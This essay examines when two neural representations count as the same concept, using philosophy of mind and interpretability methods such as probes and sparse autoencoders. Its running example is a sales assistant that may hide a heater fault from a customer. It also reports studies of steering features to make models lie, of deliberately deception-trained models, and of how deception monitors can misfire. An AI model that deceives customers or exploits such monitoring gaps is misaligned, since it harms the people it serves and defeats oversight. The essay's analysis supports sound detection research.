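# When two neural representations count as the same concept, and what that means for interpretability claims

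## What it means to say that a network represents a concept

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal states. Its findings are mostly claims that a network represents some concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness or deception. Researchers often claim sameness too, reporting that a model uses one representation of deception in two quite different conversations, that two models share a concept, or that something inside a network is the concept people express with the word "deception". Such claims need a standard for when two representations count as the same concept, but researchers usually don't state one. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) searched the machine-learning literature for testable hypotheses about learned concepts and found mostly anecdotes.

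Definitions of "concept" don't settle when two representations count as the same one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. That seems right, but identifying one unit in two contexts already requires some idea of what makes it the same unit.

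Suppose a shop runs a sales assistant built on a language model. The assistant has been given a memo saying that the thermostat sticks in one of the heaters. A customer asks whether that heater has any known defects, and the assistant answers that it has none. A researcher monitoring the model's internal activity sees that a direction labelled "deception" has become active. (*The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a similar case among its five test environments, in which a model selling cars has something to gain from concealing facts but no instruction to do so.) Whether the researcher can conclude that the model is deceiving the customer depends on whether what is happening inside the model now is the same as what happened on the earlier texts used to label the direction.

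### Points, directions and features

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes activations as the long lists of numbers a model produces between its input and its output. A layer with $d$ units produces $d$ numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

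A direction is a line through activation space along which researchers think some property varies. If $v$ is a unit vector along the line and $h$ is the current activation, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far along the line $h$ lies; a direction "becomes active" when this number rises. Earlier work looked at single neurons, which are the axes of the space, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions for them. Barez and colleagues find good support for the view that some concepts correspond to directions, but they list a fair number of counterexamples to the view that all do.

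A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. To build a deception probe, they might label replies as honest or deceptive and fit the weights that best separate the activations for the two groups. These weights define a direction in activation space. If the probe works on new examples, the activations carry information about the label, but the model may not use it.

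A sparse autoencoder does without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation $x$ from a few directions drawn from a very large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + a_i)$$

Here the $d_i$ are the directions, $f_i(x)$ is the activity of direction $i$ (ReLU turns negative values into zero), and $b$, $w_i$ and $a_i$ are numbers the autoencoder learns. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with about 34 million directions on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so it may leave out a good deal.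 A person or another model then names each direction by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common.

A sparse autoencoder's set of features is incomplete, so a missing feature is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a concept. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which a tool that translates activations into text repeatedly described thoughts about how a grader would score the task. The sparse autoencoder had no feature for this. Anthropic trusted the first tool and suspected that the autoencoder was too small.

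In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state and observe how its behavior changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for insecure code at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a security bug that did not appear without the change. When they did the same with a feature for secrecy, the model wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

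Interventions also show that a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its influence on the output. The same team gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off each active feature in turn. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer, "Sacramento". The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California did matter, but ranked 70th and 97th by activity. The team acknowledges that it picked a somewhat favourable example, but the result is still a reason for caution in the heater case, where a "deception" direction could be strongly active and have almost no effect on the reply.

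### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, such as a neuron, a direction, or a pattern of activity. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a dog, the colour red, or the fact that a heater is faulty. In a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content.

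Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that represents it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", which places features inside the network. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues gave "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout" as examples of a visual feature, which places features outside the network, though elsewhere in the same work features are directions in activation space. Recent papers still use the word in different ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reserves the word for a unit of a sparse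 autoencoder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the word's current meanings, and attributes the variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

The distinction between vehicles and contents matters for questions of sameness because the two can match independently. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is one vehicle with several contents. Two separately trained models have no vehicle in common, since a direction in one activation space is not a direction in the other, yet both may represent the same bridge. Even within one model, the same content may have several vehicles. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests need not be the only structure that represents refusal. So "these two models have the same feature"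 could be a claim about what the models represent or about how they represent it, and evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts current notions of representation by how much they require. On the most permissive, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A stricter notion requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could use. A linear probe roughly tests for such a format. The strictest notion requires that the system actually use the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also sets a demanding standard, defining a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something and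 thereby drive appropriate behaviour. That is the sense worth using in safety work, even though philosophers dispute whether a representation's content explains anything that its vehicle doesn't. By this standard, the researcher watching the heater conversation has shown little so far, because a high probe reading is evidence that the information is in a usable format, and it would take an intervention to show that the network uses it.

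### Three kinds of sameness claim

Some claims concern one model in different contexts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found is active on both text about the bridge and photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another feature is active on the word "bridge" in several languages. A feature's label does not show how far it generalizes. In the same model, features for elements of Python code generalized to some extent to Java, but not to Haskell, which is less similar to Python. A feature can also respond to more than a monitor is meant to detect. Anthropic warns that its emotion probes pick up the emotions of any character in the conversation, including the assistant, the user or someone in a story. If the "deception" direction also responds to any character, it might become active because the customer has just complained about being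 cheated by another shop.

Other claims compare two models, or one model at two stages of training. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) examines whether one vision model encodes the same concepts as another. Its main method tries to predict how strongly each concept is present in one model from the concepts found in the other, and uses the error to score the match. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small forum study, compares a model that researchers deliberately trained to deceive with its base model. The comparison suggested that deceptive training had created some of the features associated with concealment and amplified others that the base model already had. Describing a feature as amplified means claiming that it is the same feature before and after training.

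The remaining claims match a model with a human. The common practical test for these claims is lenient. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a concept as a function $c(x)$ that gives the probability that, for instance, image $x$ contains a dog. A neuron represents the concept if its activation $f(x)$ classifies such images successfully, and one measure of success is the probability that $f(x) = c(x)$. Freiesleben also requires that the part of the model be active on instances of the concept, and that removing or altering it remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition is active when the model adds, and without it the model can no longer do sums it could do before. Freiesleben concludes that, by this stricter test, the evidence that single units represent human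 concepts is very weak.

The researcher in the shop relies on more than one of these claims. Calling the direction "deception" assumes that the model and humans share the concept. If the label came from short stories about liars, applying it to a sales conversation assumes that the direction means the same thing in both. And if the shop has updated its model since then, the reading also assumes that the direction still represents the same concept after the update.

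### Falsehood, lie and deception

The human side of that match needs care as well, because everyday talk runs three things together.

- A falsehood is a statement that is not true, whatever the speaker believes.
- A lie, on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it.
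- Deception, on the standard view that Williams and colleagues report, is intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief.

Each can occur without the others. In the table, I assume for the sake of argument that the assistant has beliefs and intentions, and that the customer believes whatever the assistant tells them.

| What happens in the shop | Falsehood | Lie | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
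| The assistant knows of the fault and denies it | yes | yes | yes |
| It thinks the memo is about another heater, and says there is no fault | yes | no | no |
| It knows of the fault and says, truly, that the heater passed every factory test, so that the customer will think it sound | no | no | yes |
| The customer asks it to play a crooked salesman, and in that role it denies the fault | yes | no | no |
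| It wrongly believes that a sound heater is faulty, and denies any fault in order to mislead | no | yes | no |

The last row has the same structure as a Sartre story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators about a comrade's hiding place and, by bad luck, names the right one. He lied, but what he said was true, and he deceived nobody about where the man is.

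For language models, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which a model deceives when it deliberately tries, by hiding or inventing facts, to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so the last row would now count as deception. The definition still requires intention and belief, and whether models have either is highly controversial.

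A direction that separates the first row of the table from an honest reply might track falsehood, a mismatch with what the model takes to be true, an aim to mislead, or dishonesty as a topic. Templeton and colleagues caution, about their own deception-related features, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things. Experiments on deception detectors have started to distinguish these possibilities. A concept can also be defined more broadly or more narrowly. Williams and colleagues imagine one mechanism that hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that holds back a diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care. All three conceal information the model has, and a monitor could easily flag them as the same thing.

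### Four demands on a standard

Philosophers and psychologists faced this problem long ago with human concepts, and their examples can be used to test any proposed standard. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept, the representation itself, from the thinker's conceptions, the information stored with it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much of that information is part of what makes it that concept.

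A standard for when a network represents a concept has to allow for error. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles is wrong about arthritis, which is possible only if their concept still refers to arthritis. A standard based only on correlation does not allow for this. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone cannot explain why they misrepresent it. Similarly, if the "deception" direction represented whatever activates it, its activation on a sarcastic remark would never be a false alarm, because the direction would accurately represent deception-or-sarcasm.

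It also has to distinguish different ways of thinking about the same thing. Ancient Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus and did not realise that both were of the same planet. The shop's assistant might likewise represent the fault in the memo and the cause of a customer's overheated bedroom without recognising that both are the sticking thermostat. A researcher who counted these as one concept would wrongly expect the assistant to warn the customer.

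Different thinkers must be able to share a concept. A heating engineer and a customer can talk to each other about thermostats even though the engineer knows far more about them. If sharing a concept required having all the same information, hardly any two people would share one, and we could reject claims that models share concepts with each other or with people without measuring anything.

A concept must also remain the same concept through some learning. Freiesleben notes that learning a concept comes in degrees. A child may be able to add positive numbers but not yet negative ones, and when she learns the rest, she is getting better at the same thing, addition. Other lessons may give her a new concept instead of improving an old one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is evidence that a child doesn't properly grasp division until she understands that repeated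 division never reaches zero. Further training of a model likewise raises the question of whether its "deception" direction still represents the same concept or a new one.

The demands conflict. A coarse standard, which ignores most of what a thinker knows, better accounts for sharing and learning, but we need a finer one to account for the Babylonians' two concepts of one planet.

There are three competing standards for whether two representations count as the same concept. The first is whether they pick out the same thing in the world. The second is whether they play the same causal role, meaning that they have the same causes and effects in a person's reasoning or a network's computation. The third is whether they match geometrically, meaning that they occupy matching positions relative to the other representations in their respective spaces.

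## Same reference: picking out the same thing in the world

If reference is the standard, two representations are the same concept when they pick out the same thing, even if they differ in other ways. The heating engineer and the customer then share a concept of thermostats, and either can be wrong about thermostats while still thinking about them.

### Three strengths of the standard

People who say that two representations pick out the same thing may mean any of three claims, and each is stronger than the one before:

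- The two give the same verdicts on the inputs someone has tested.
- They would give the same verdicts in every possible case.
- They pick out the same property.

The stock example in philosophy is a pair of concepts, *creature with a heart* and *creature with a kidney*. Suppose that every actual creature with one organ also has the other. A vet who sorted animals by listening for a heartbeat and a vet who sorted them by scanning for kidneys would produce identical lists, however many animals they examined. The two concepts would be coextensive, meaning that they apply to exactly the same actual cases. But an animal could have a heart and some other way of cleaning its blood, so the concepts don't agree in every possible case. (A surgeon who removes both of a patient's kidneys produces a creature with a heart and no kidney, so the supposition isn't even quite true.)

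It is harder to say whether two concepts pick out the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible case. Any possible closed figure with straight sides has three angles exactly when it has three sides, yet one concept is about angles and the other is about sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a view on which properties differ only if their causal powers do. On this view, having a heart and having a kidney are different properties because hearts pump and kidneys filter. If having three angles and having three sides have the same causal powers, they are one property that we represent in two ways.

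Falsehood and deception are much easier to separate than these. The heater assistant can deceive a customer with a true remark about factory tests, or say something false by mistake. But researchers will see the difference only if their own tests include such cases.

### Labelling by accuracy

Researchers who name a neuron, a direction or a probe by how well it classifies examples are relying on the weakest of the three claims. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the procedure in general terms. The researcher starts with a set $C$ of candidate concepts and $n$ test inputs, turns the neuron's activity $f$ into a yes or a no, and chooses the concept that agrees with it most often:

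$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = c(x_i)]$$

The resulting name depends on which candidate names the researcher considered and which inputs were in the test. The paper gives the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If nearly all the X-rays of cloudy lungs in the test set came from that hospital, both labels would score well.

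The paper also proves how far a score can mislead through bad luck in sampling. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the measured accuracy of every candidate lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For 1,000 test inputs and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 4 percentage points for a single candidate and 7 points for a thousand candidates. "True accuracy" here means accuracy on further inputs from the same distribution as the test, which is a serious limitation for safety work.

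Suppose a detector tracks falsehood perfectly, and its makers believe that it tracks deception. They test it on 1,000 replies that people have correctly labelled as deceptive or not. The detector goes wrong exactly where the two properties come apart, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{cases where falsehood and deception differ}}{\text{all cases}}$$

If falsehood and deception differ in 20 of the 1,000 test cases, the detector scores 98 per cent. Its makers can correctly say, with some confidence, that its accuracy on replies of this kind is at least 93 per cent. After the shop installs it, customers ask awkward questions and the assistant often answers with misleading truths. Falsehood and deception now differ in 300 of 1,000 replies, and the detector scores 70 per cent. The detector still tracks falsehood rather than deception, exactly as it did in the tests.

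The makers could have found this out by choosing different cases. If 500 of the 1,000 replies had been either false but not deceptive or deceptive but not false, the falsehood detector would have scored 50 per cent and a real deception detector 100. But the makers would first have had to consider that their detector might be detecting falsehood, and there are many other properties it might be detecting. A detector that only detected deception in English, or deception about household goods, could still get a perfect score on the improved test.

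Accuracy is also a poor measure when the concept is rare. In one of the paper's simulations, the concept is present in 1 input in 1,000 and the neuron is active on 50 in 1,000. The neuron is active on 90 per cent of the inputs that contain the concept, and its accuracy is 95 per cent, yet 98 per cent of its activations are on inputs without the concept. A neuron that was never active would have an accuracy of 99.9 per cent.

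### The disjunction problem

Since no finite test can establish that two representations pick out the same property, we need an account of what ties a representation to a property. The obvious candidate is causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

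On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the objection to this theory the disjunction problem, and he did the most to develop it.

1. Dogs cause a certain state, X, and we would like to say that X means *dog*.
2. One evening, in bad light, a fox causes X.
3. We would like to say that the thinker has mistaken a fox for a dog.
4. But if X means whatever causes it, X means *dog or fox*.
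5. The animal is a dog or a fox, so the thinker has made no mistake.

The same reasoning turns every error into a correct application. Other causes of X are also a problem. Someone may think of dogs on hearing the question "What kind of animal is Fido?", and an electrode might produce the same state with no dog, fox or question present. Even when a dog does cause X, it does so through reflected light and a pattern on the retina, so we still have to explain why X means *dog* and not *doggish pattern on the retina*.

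The same applies to networks, where researchers who amplify a direction by hand play the role of the electrode. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude from the disjunction problem that correlation between activations and the world can't determine what the activations represent. They are arguing against the claim that large models are converging on a single picture of reality, but their point applies equally to a probe with a high score. The probe's readings may correlate with deception, with certain phrases that deceptive speakers use, and with the presence of either, and we can't tell from the correlation which of these the model represents.

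Fodor's own solution was that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Foxes cause X only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause X if foxes didn't. This handles the fox case well but has more difficulty with the electrode, which would produce X whether or not dogs did.

### Functions

A more popular answer is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating or responding to. On the usual account of functions, a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that explains why hearts still exist. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping helped their owners survive, so pumping is the function. A heart that has stopped still has this function but fails to perform it. If mental states have functions in the same sense, they can also fail to perform them, so the response to the fox can be a mistake after all.

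Fred Dretske's version begins with indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. R represents C if evolution or learning recruited R because it indicated C. Dretske applied this to a kind of ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets pull it along the earth's magnetic field, down towards the oxygen-free sediment where it can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium upwards to its death. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the nearby magnetic field, they have made no error. Selection seems to have favoured indicating both.

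In the standard example, a frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what its visual state represents. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. Their past use of it fed the frog only when food was in front of it, so on her theory the state represents frog food. Neander looks at the system that produces the state. The frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for doing so, and on her theory the state represents something small, dark and moving. If someone flicks a small dark pellet past the frog, the frog misrepresents it on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

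Neander offers this as a theory of perception only, but the two approaches would also disagree about a language model. Suppose trainers penalised a model for lies that human reviewers caught, and the model developed an internal state that helps it avoid the penalty. If we follow Millikan, we ask what had to be true for the state to help the model avoid the penalty during training, which may be *a reviewer would catch this*. If we follow Neander, we ask what the state is sensitive to, which may be some pattern in the wording. If so, a researcher who had labelled the state "deception" would be wrong on either approach.

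A network has no evolutionary past, so its functions would have to come from training. Nicholas Shea, whose account Landau and Keren favour for artificial systems, allows functions to come from any process that stabilises successful behaviour, including learning from feedback. Fodor objected to deriving functions from learning. Suppose a pupil learns to use X for dogs, and after the lessons end, a fox triggers X. The fox would also have triggered X during the lessons, so we could equally say that the pupil learned *dog or fox*. We can't appeal to what the teacher intended without assuming the kind of content we set out to explain. The same problem arises in machine learning, because a training set always leaves things out. If it contained no examples of sarcasm, it is hard to say whether the model learned *deception* or the broader concept *deception or sarcasm*.

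The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no method of separating the right causes from the wrong ones is generally accepted. I think function is still the best candidate for networks, because we know a lot about how they were trained.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates a strange consequence of theories that rely on history. A random collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. This duplicate, Swampman, goes home, talks to Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But no selection or learning shaped his brain, so if content depends on functions and functions depend on history, he has no beliefs about anything.

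Many people find this absurd. Defenders of function-based theories reply that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Dretske imagined a junkyard storm that happens to produce a copy of his old car, in which the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Nothing ever made this part a gauge, yet we feel like calling it broken. Shea accepts that Swampman starts out without settled contents, but adds that he would acquire them as he learned from feedback.

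Swampman's counterpart would be a model whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained model. An ordinary copy doesn't qualify, because the copying links it to the original's training. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on the trained model and the accidental one, and if the trained one would mislead customers about heaters, so would the other. Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can therefore ignore its history. Some philosophers conclude that science in general should classify things by their present causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that biologists don't do this, since they count the failed kidneys of dialysis patients as kidneys. History matters when we want to say that something has gone wrong, such as when a monitor raises a false alarm.

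### What training supplies

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a language model adds a particular vector to its activations when it turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to the activations for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The method was unreliable and had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The result is still evidence that the model uses this internal structure, but it doesn't settle whether the structure is about cities and countries or about which words follow which.

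Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, separates the two with an example. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard, a model that hadn't been retrained would still answer "Warsaw". The model would have failed if its task were to name capitals, but succeeded if its task were to predict what people write, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

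Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at what the training rewarded. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights according to the difference between the predicted word and the actual next word. If the likeliest continuation is false, the algorithm does nothing to discourage it. Many models then go through a second stage, where people compare answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. The people may well prefer an answer because it is true, so this stage can select for accuracy about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also argue that some models tuned on human feedback have the causal and historical relations to the world that representation requires. They don't think a camera or a body is necessary for this, or that either would be enough.

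I find this plausible for capital cities and less so for deception. A reviewer who can't inspect the heater can only reward answers that seem true, including convincing lies. Wu (2026) raises a more general doubt in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. A state may summarise statistical patterns in text very well without the system ever using it to stand for anything, and Wu thinks it is unclear whether language models do more than this.

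### Whether language models refer at all

Bender and Koller make the best-known argument that the representations of text-only models don't refer to things in the world. They imagine a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to the telegraph messages of the two people stranded there. It eventually learns the patterns well enough to cut the cable and answer one of them in the other's place. But it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. A model that has received only text seems to be in the same position.

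Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that people refer to things they know almost nothing about. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, although everything he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel better. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would refer to nobody. The text a model learns from has this kind of history, so the words it produces may refer as Luke's do. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this, and they think it depends on whether a model counts as a member of our linguistic community.

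Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that history isn't enough without intentions. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. If a model has no intentions, nothing settles what its word "bat" refers to, and they think the same problem affects words in general. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, disagree. They hold that an ordinary theory of human language already covers what chatbots produce, without attributing mental states to them.

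Much of this dispute is about words, so interpretability researchers can set that part aside. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) distinguishes whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does. A library doesn't itself refer to anything, even though its books do. A direction in activation space isn't an English word and isn't part of the history of the name "Peano". So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about what the shop's assistant writes, someone who says that a direction inside it refers to deception still needs an argument based on how the model acquired and uses that direction.

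### Twin Earth

If history helps to fix reference, two systems can be exactly alike inside and still refer to different things. The usual illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. In 1700 nobody on either planet knew what the liquid was made of. Yet an English speaker's word "water" referred to H₂O and the twin's referred to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had been talking about. Putnam concluded that meanings aren't in the head. Several philosophers, including Jacquette (2016) in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, have questioned how much the case shows.

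Suppose engineers on each planet train a network from the same starting weights on texts that match letter for letter. They end up with identical networks. If the networks' internal states refer to things because of their history, the state for water refers to H₂O in one network and to XYZ in the other.

Identical internal states can refer to different things even on the same planet. Two shops might run the same assistant and each sell a heater called the Alba, made by different firms. The assistants could be in exactly the same internal state while one is concealing a fault and the other is telling the truth. No probe, intervention or comparison of activations would reveal the difference, so somebody would have to examine the heaters.

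### Frege's puzzle

The main objection to reference as a standard is that it is too coarse. Gottlob Frege noticed in 1892 that it can be news to someone that the evening star is the morning star, but never that the evening star is the evening star, even though both names refer to Venus. A rational person can believe that the evening star is a planet and doubt that the morning star is. If concepts with the same reference were the same concept, this person would believe and doubt the same thing. Frege concluded that a name has a sense as well as a reference, where a sense is a way the thing is presented.

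The puzzle matters for predicting what a model will do. Suppose the shop's assistant is careful to tell the truth to the company's auditor but much less careful with customers, and the auditor comes in as a customer. The assistant may have separate representations of the auditor and the customer. Both refer to the same person, but only one makes the assistant honest. A researcher who counted them as a single concept would wrongly predict the assistant's answer about the heater.

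Philosophers who keep reference as the standard can reply by limiting what the standard is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most function-based theories aim to explain what a state refers to and leave how the state presents that thing to some other theory. That is reasonable, but the auditor example shows that safety researchers will need the other theory too. Philosophers can also reply that the two representations may have different parts. A concept of three-angled figures contains a concept of angles, which a concept of three-sided figures lacks, so the two can differ in what their parts refer to even if the wholes pick out the same property. This reply doesn't help with concepts that have no parts.

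Fodor replies that the two concepts have the same content but different vehicles. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe a project that combines the idea that the mind is a kind of computer with the idea that content is only a causal or lawful relation to the world. A computer operates on symbols according to their form, so a thinker's two symbols for Venus can feed into different computations, just as a program can treat two names for the same file differently. The assistant's two representations of the auditor would be two vehicles, perhaps two directions in activation space, and only one would be connected to whatever makes the assistant tell the truth.

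This works well within a single model, but it is harder to apply when we compare two models, or a model with a person. Two separately trained networks have no vehicles in common, so if different vehicles always meant different concepts, the networks could never share a concept. If we ignore vehicles, only reference is left, and the two concepts of Venus become one again. Fodor's reply therefore needs a way to determine when vehicles in different thinkers are of the same kind. Physical form can't determine this, because a brain and a network have so little of it in common. The most likely alternative is the role the vehicles play in each thinker's reasoning.

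## Same role in thought: inference and the problem of holism

The shop assistant's two representations of the auditor refer to one person but lead to different behaviour. According to conceptual role semantics, this difference makes them two concepts. On this theory, a representation gets its meaning from its role in the thinker's perception, reasoning and decisions.

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, includes in this role both the effects a thought has and those it would have had in other circumstances. Block excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as when a happy thought benefits the thinker's immune system.

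The theory is most convincing for words that nobody can define one at a time. Physics students learn "force", "mass", "momentum" and "kinetic energy" together by using them to solve problems, not one by one from definitions in everyday terms. For the same reason, Block thinks, modern scientists can't understand the theory of phlogiston (a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things) without picking up some eighteenth-century habits of inference.

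Identifying concepts by their role in thought also solves Frege's puzzle easily. Someone who wants to see the evening star looks out after sunset, while someone who wants to see the morning star looks out before sunrise. The two concepts have different roles, although both refer to Venus. Since a role isn't tied to any particular material, a brain and an artificial network could in principle share one.

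### Peacocke's possession conditions

"Role in thought" is vague, and Christopher Peacocke tries to make it exact in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the book's main principles and criticises them. Peacocke starts with the principle that two concepts differ if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into a potentially informative one, as happens with Frege's two names for Venus.

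Peacocke then identifies each concept by what it takes to possess it. To possess the concept *and*, a thinker must have a concept $C$ for which they find these three steps "primitively compelling", and must find them so because of their form (the premises are above the line and the conclusion below):

$$\frac{p \quad q}{p\;C\;q} \qquad\qquad \frac{p\;C\;q}{p} \qquad\qquad \frac{p\;C\;q}{q}$$

A step is primitively compelling if the thinker finds it compelling, hasn't derived it from other premises or principles, and can have the concept without treating the step's correctness as answerable to anything else. The three steps also determine what *and* refers to, because they all preserve truth only if "$p$ and $q$" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. In general, a concept refers to whatever would make the practices in its possession condition correct, given how the world is.

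Ludwig points out that *and* is one of the most favourable cases for Peacocke's account. For most concepts, he finds it very implausible that only one assignment of references would make the thinker's practices rational. The account may also be circular, because finding a step compelling because of its form seems to require recognising the form, and that takes concepts of the general kind Peacocke is trying to explain. If no recognition is necessary, it is unclear what "compelling" means. We can measure how readily a language model takes a step, but the model could take it readily for reasons unrelated to its form.

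### Adding reference to role

Twin Earth is a problem for the view that meaning is only role, because "water" has the same role on both planets but refers to different things. Two-factor theories therefore give a concept two kinds of content: its role inside the thinker and its reference, which a causal or function-based theory might explain. On these theories, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" differ in role but have the same reference. Gilbert Harman prefers a single "long-arm" role that includes the thinker's relations to things outside the head.

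Fodor and Ernie Lepore ask what ties a sentence's inferential role to its truth conditions. They ask, for example, why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that this is a question for anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions, whether or not they call them two factors of meaning. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the question. Peacocke does answer it, by proposing that a concept's role and the world together determine its reference.

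### The holism objection

Conceptual role semantics faces a more serious objection, which Fodor and Lepore pressed hardest:

1. Some of the inferences a thinker makes with a concept help to make it the concept it is.
2. No principled line separates these inferences from the rest.
3. So all the inferences count.
4. If two thinkers differ in a single belief, they differ in some of the inferences they make with the concepts in that belief.
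5. So those concepts are different concepts in the two thinkers.
6. Those concepts take part in inferences with other concepts, which must therefore differ too, and so on through everything the thinkers can think about.
7. No two thinkers have all the same beliefs, so no two thinkers share a concept.

The conclusion that every concept depends on every other is called holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) shows how quickly this dependence spreads: "squirrel" has inferential links to "animal", which has links to "koala", which has links to "Australia". According to the same entry, two people could then never disagree about whether dogs make good pets, because the one who said no would mean something else by "dog", and nobody could change their mind about it. For interpretability, holism would mean that a researcher's label for a "deception" direction stopped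 being correct whenever the model learned anything, even something unrelated to deception.

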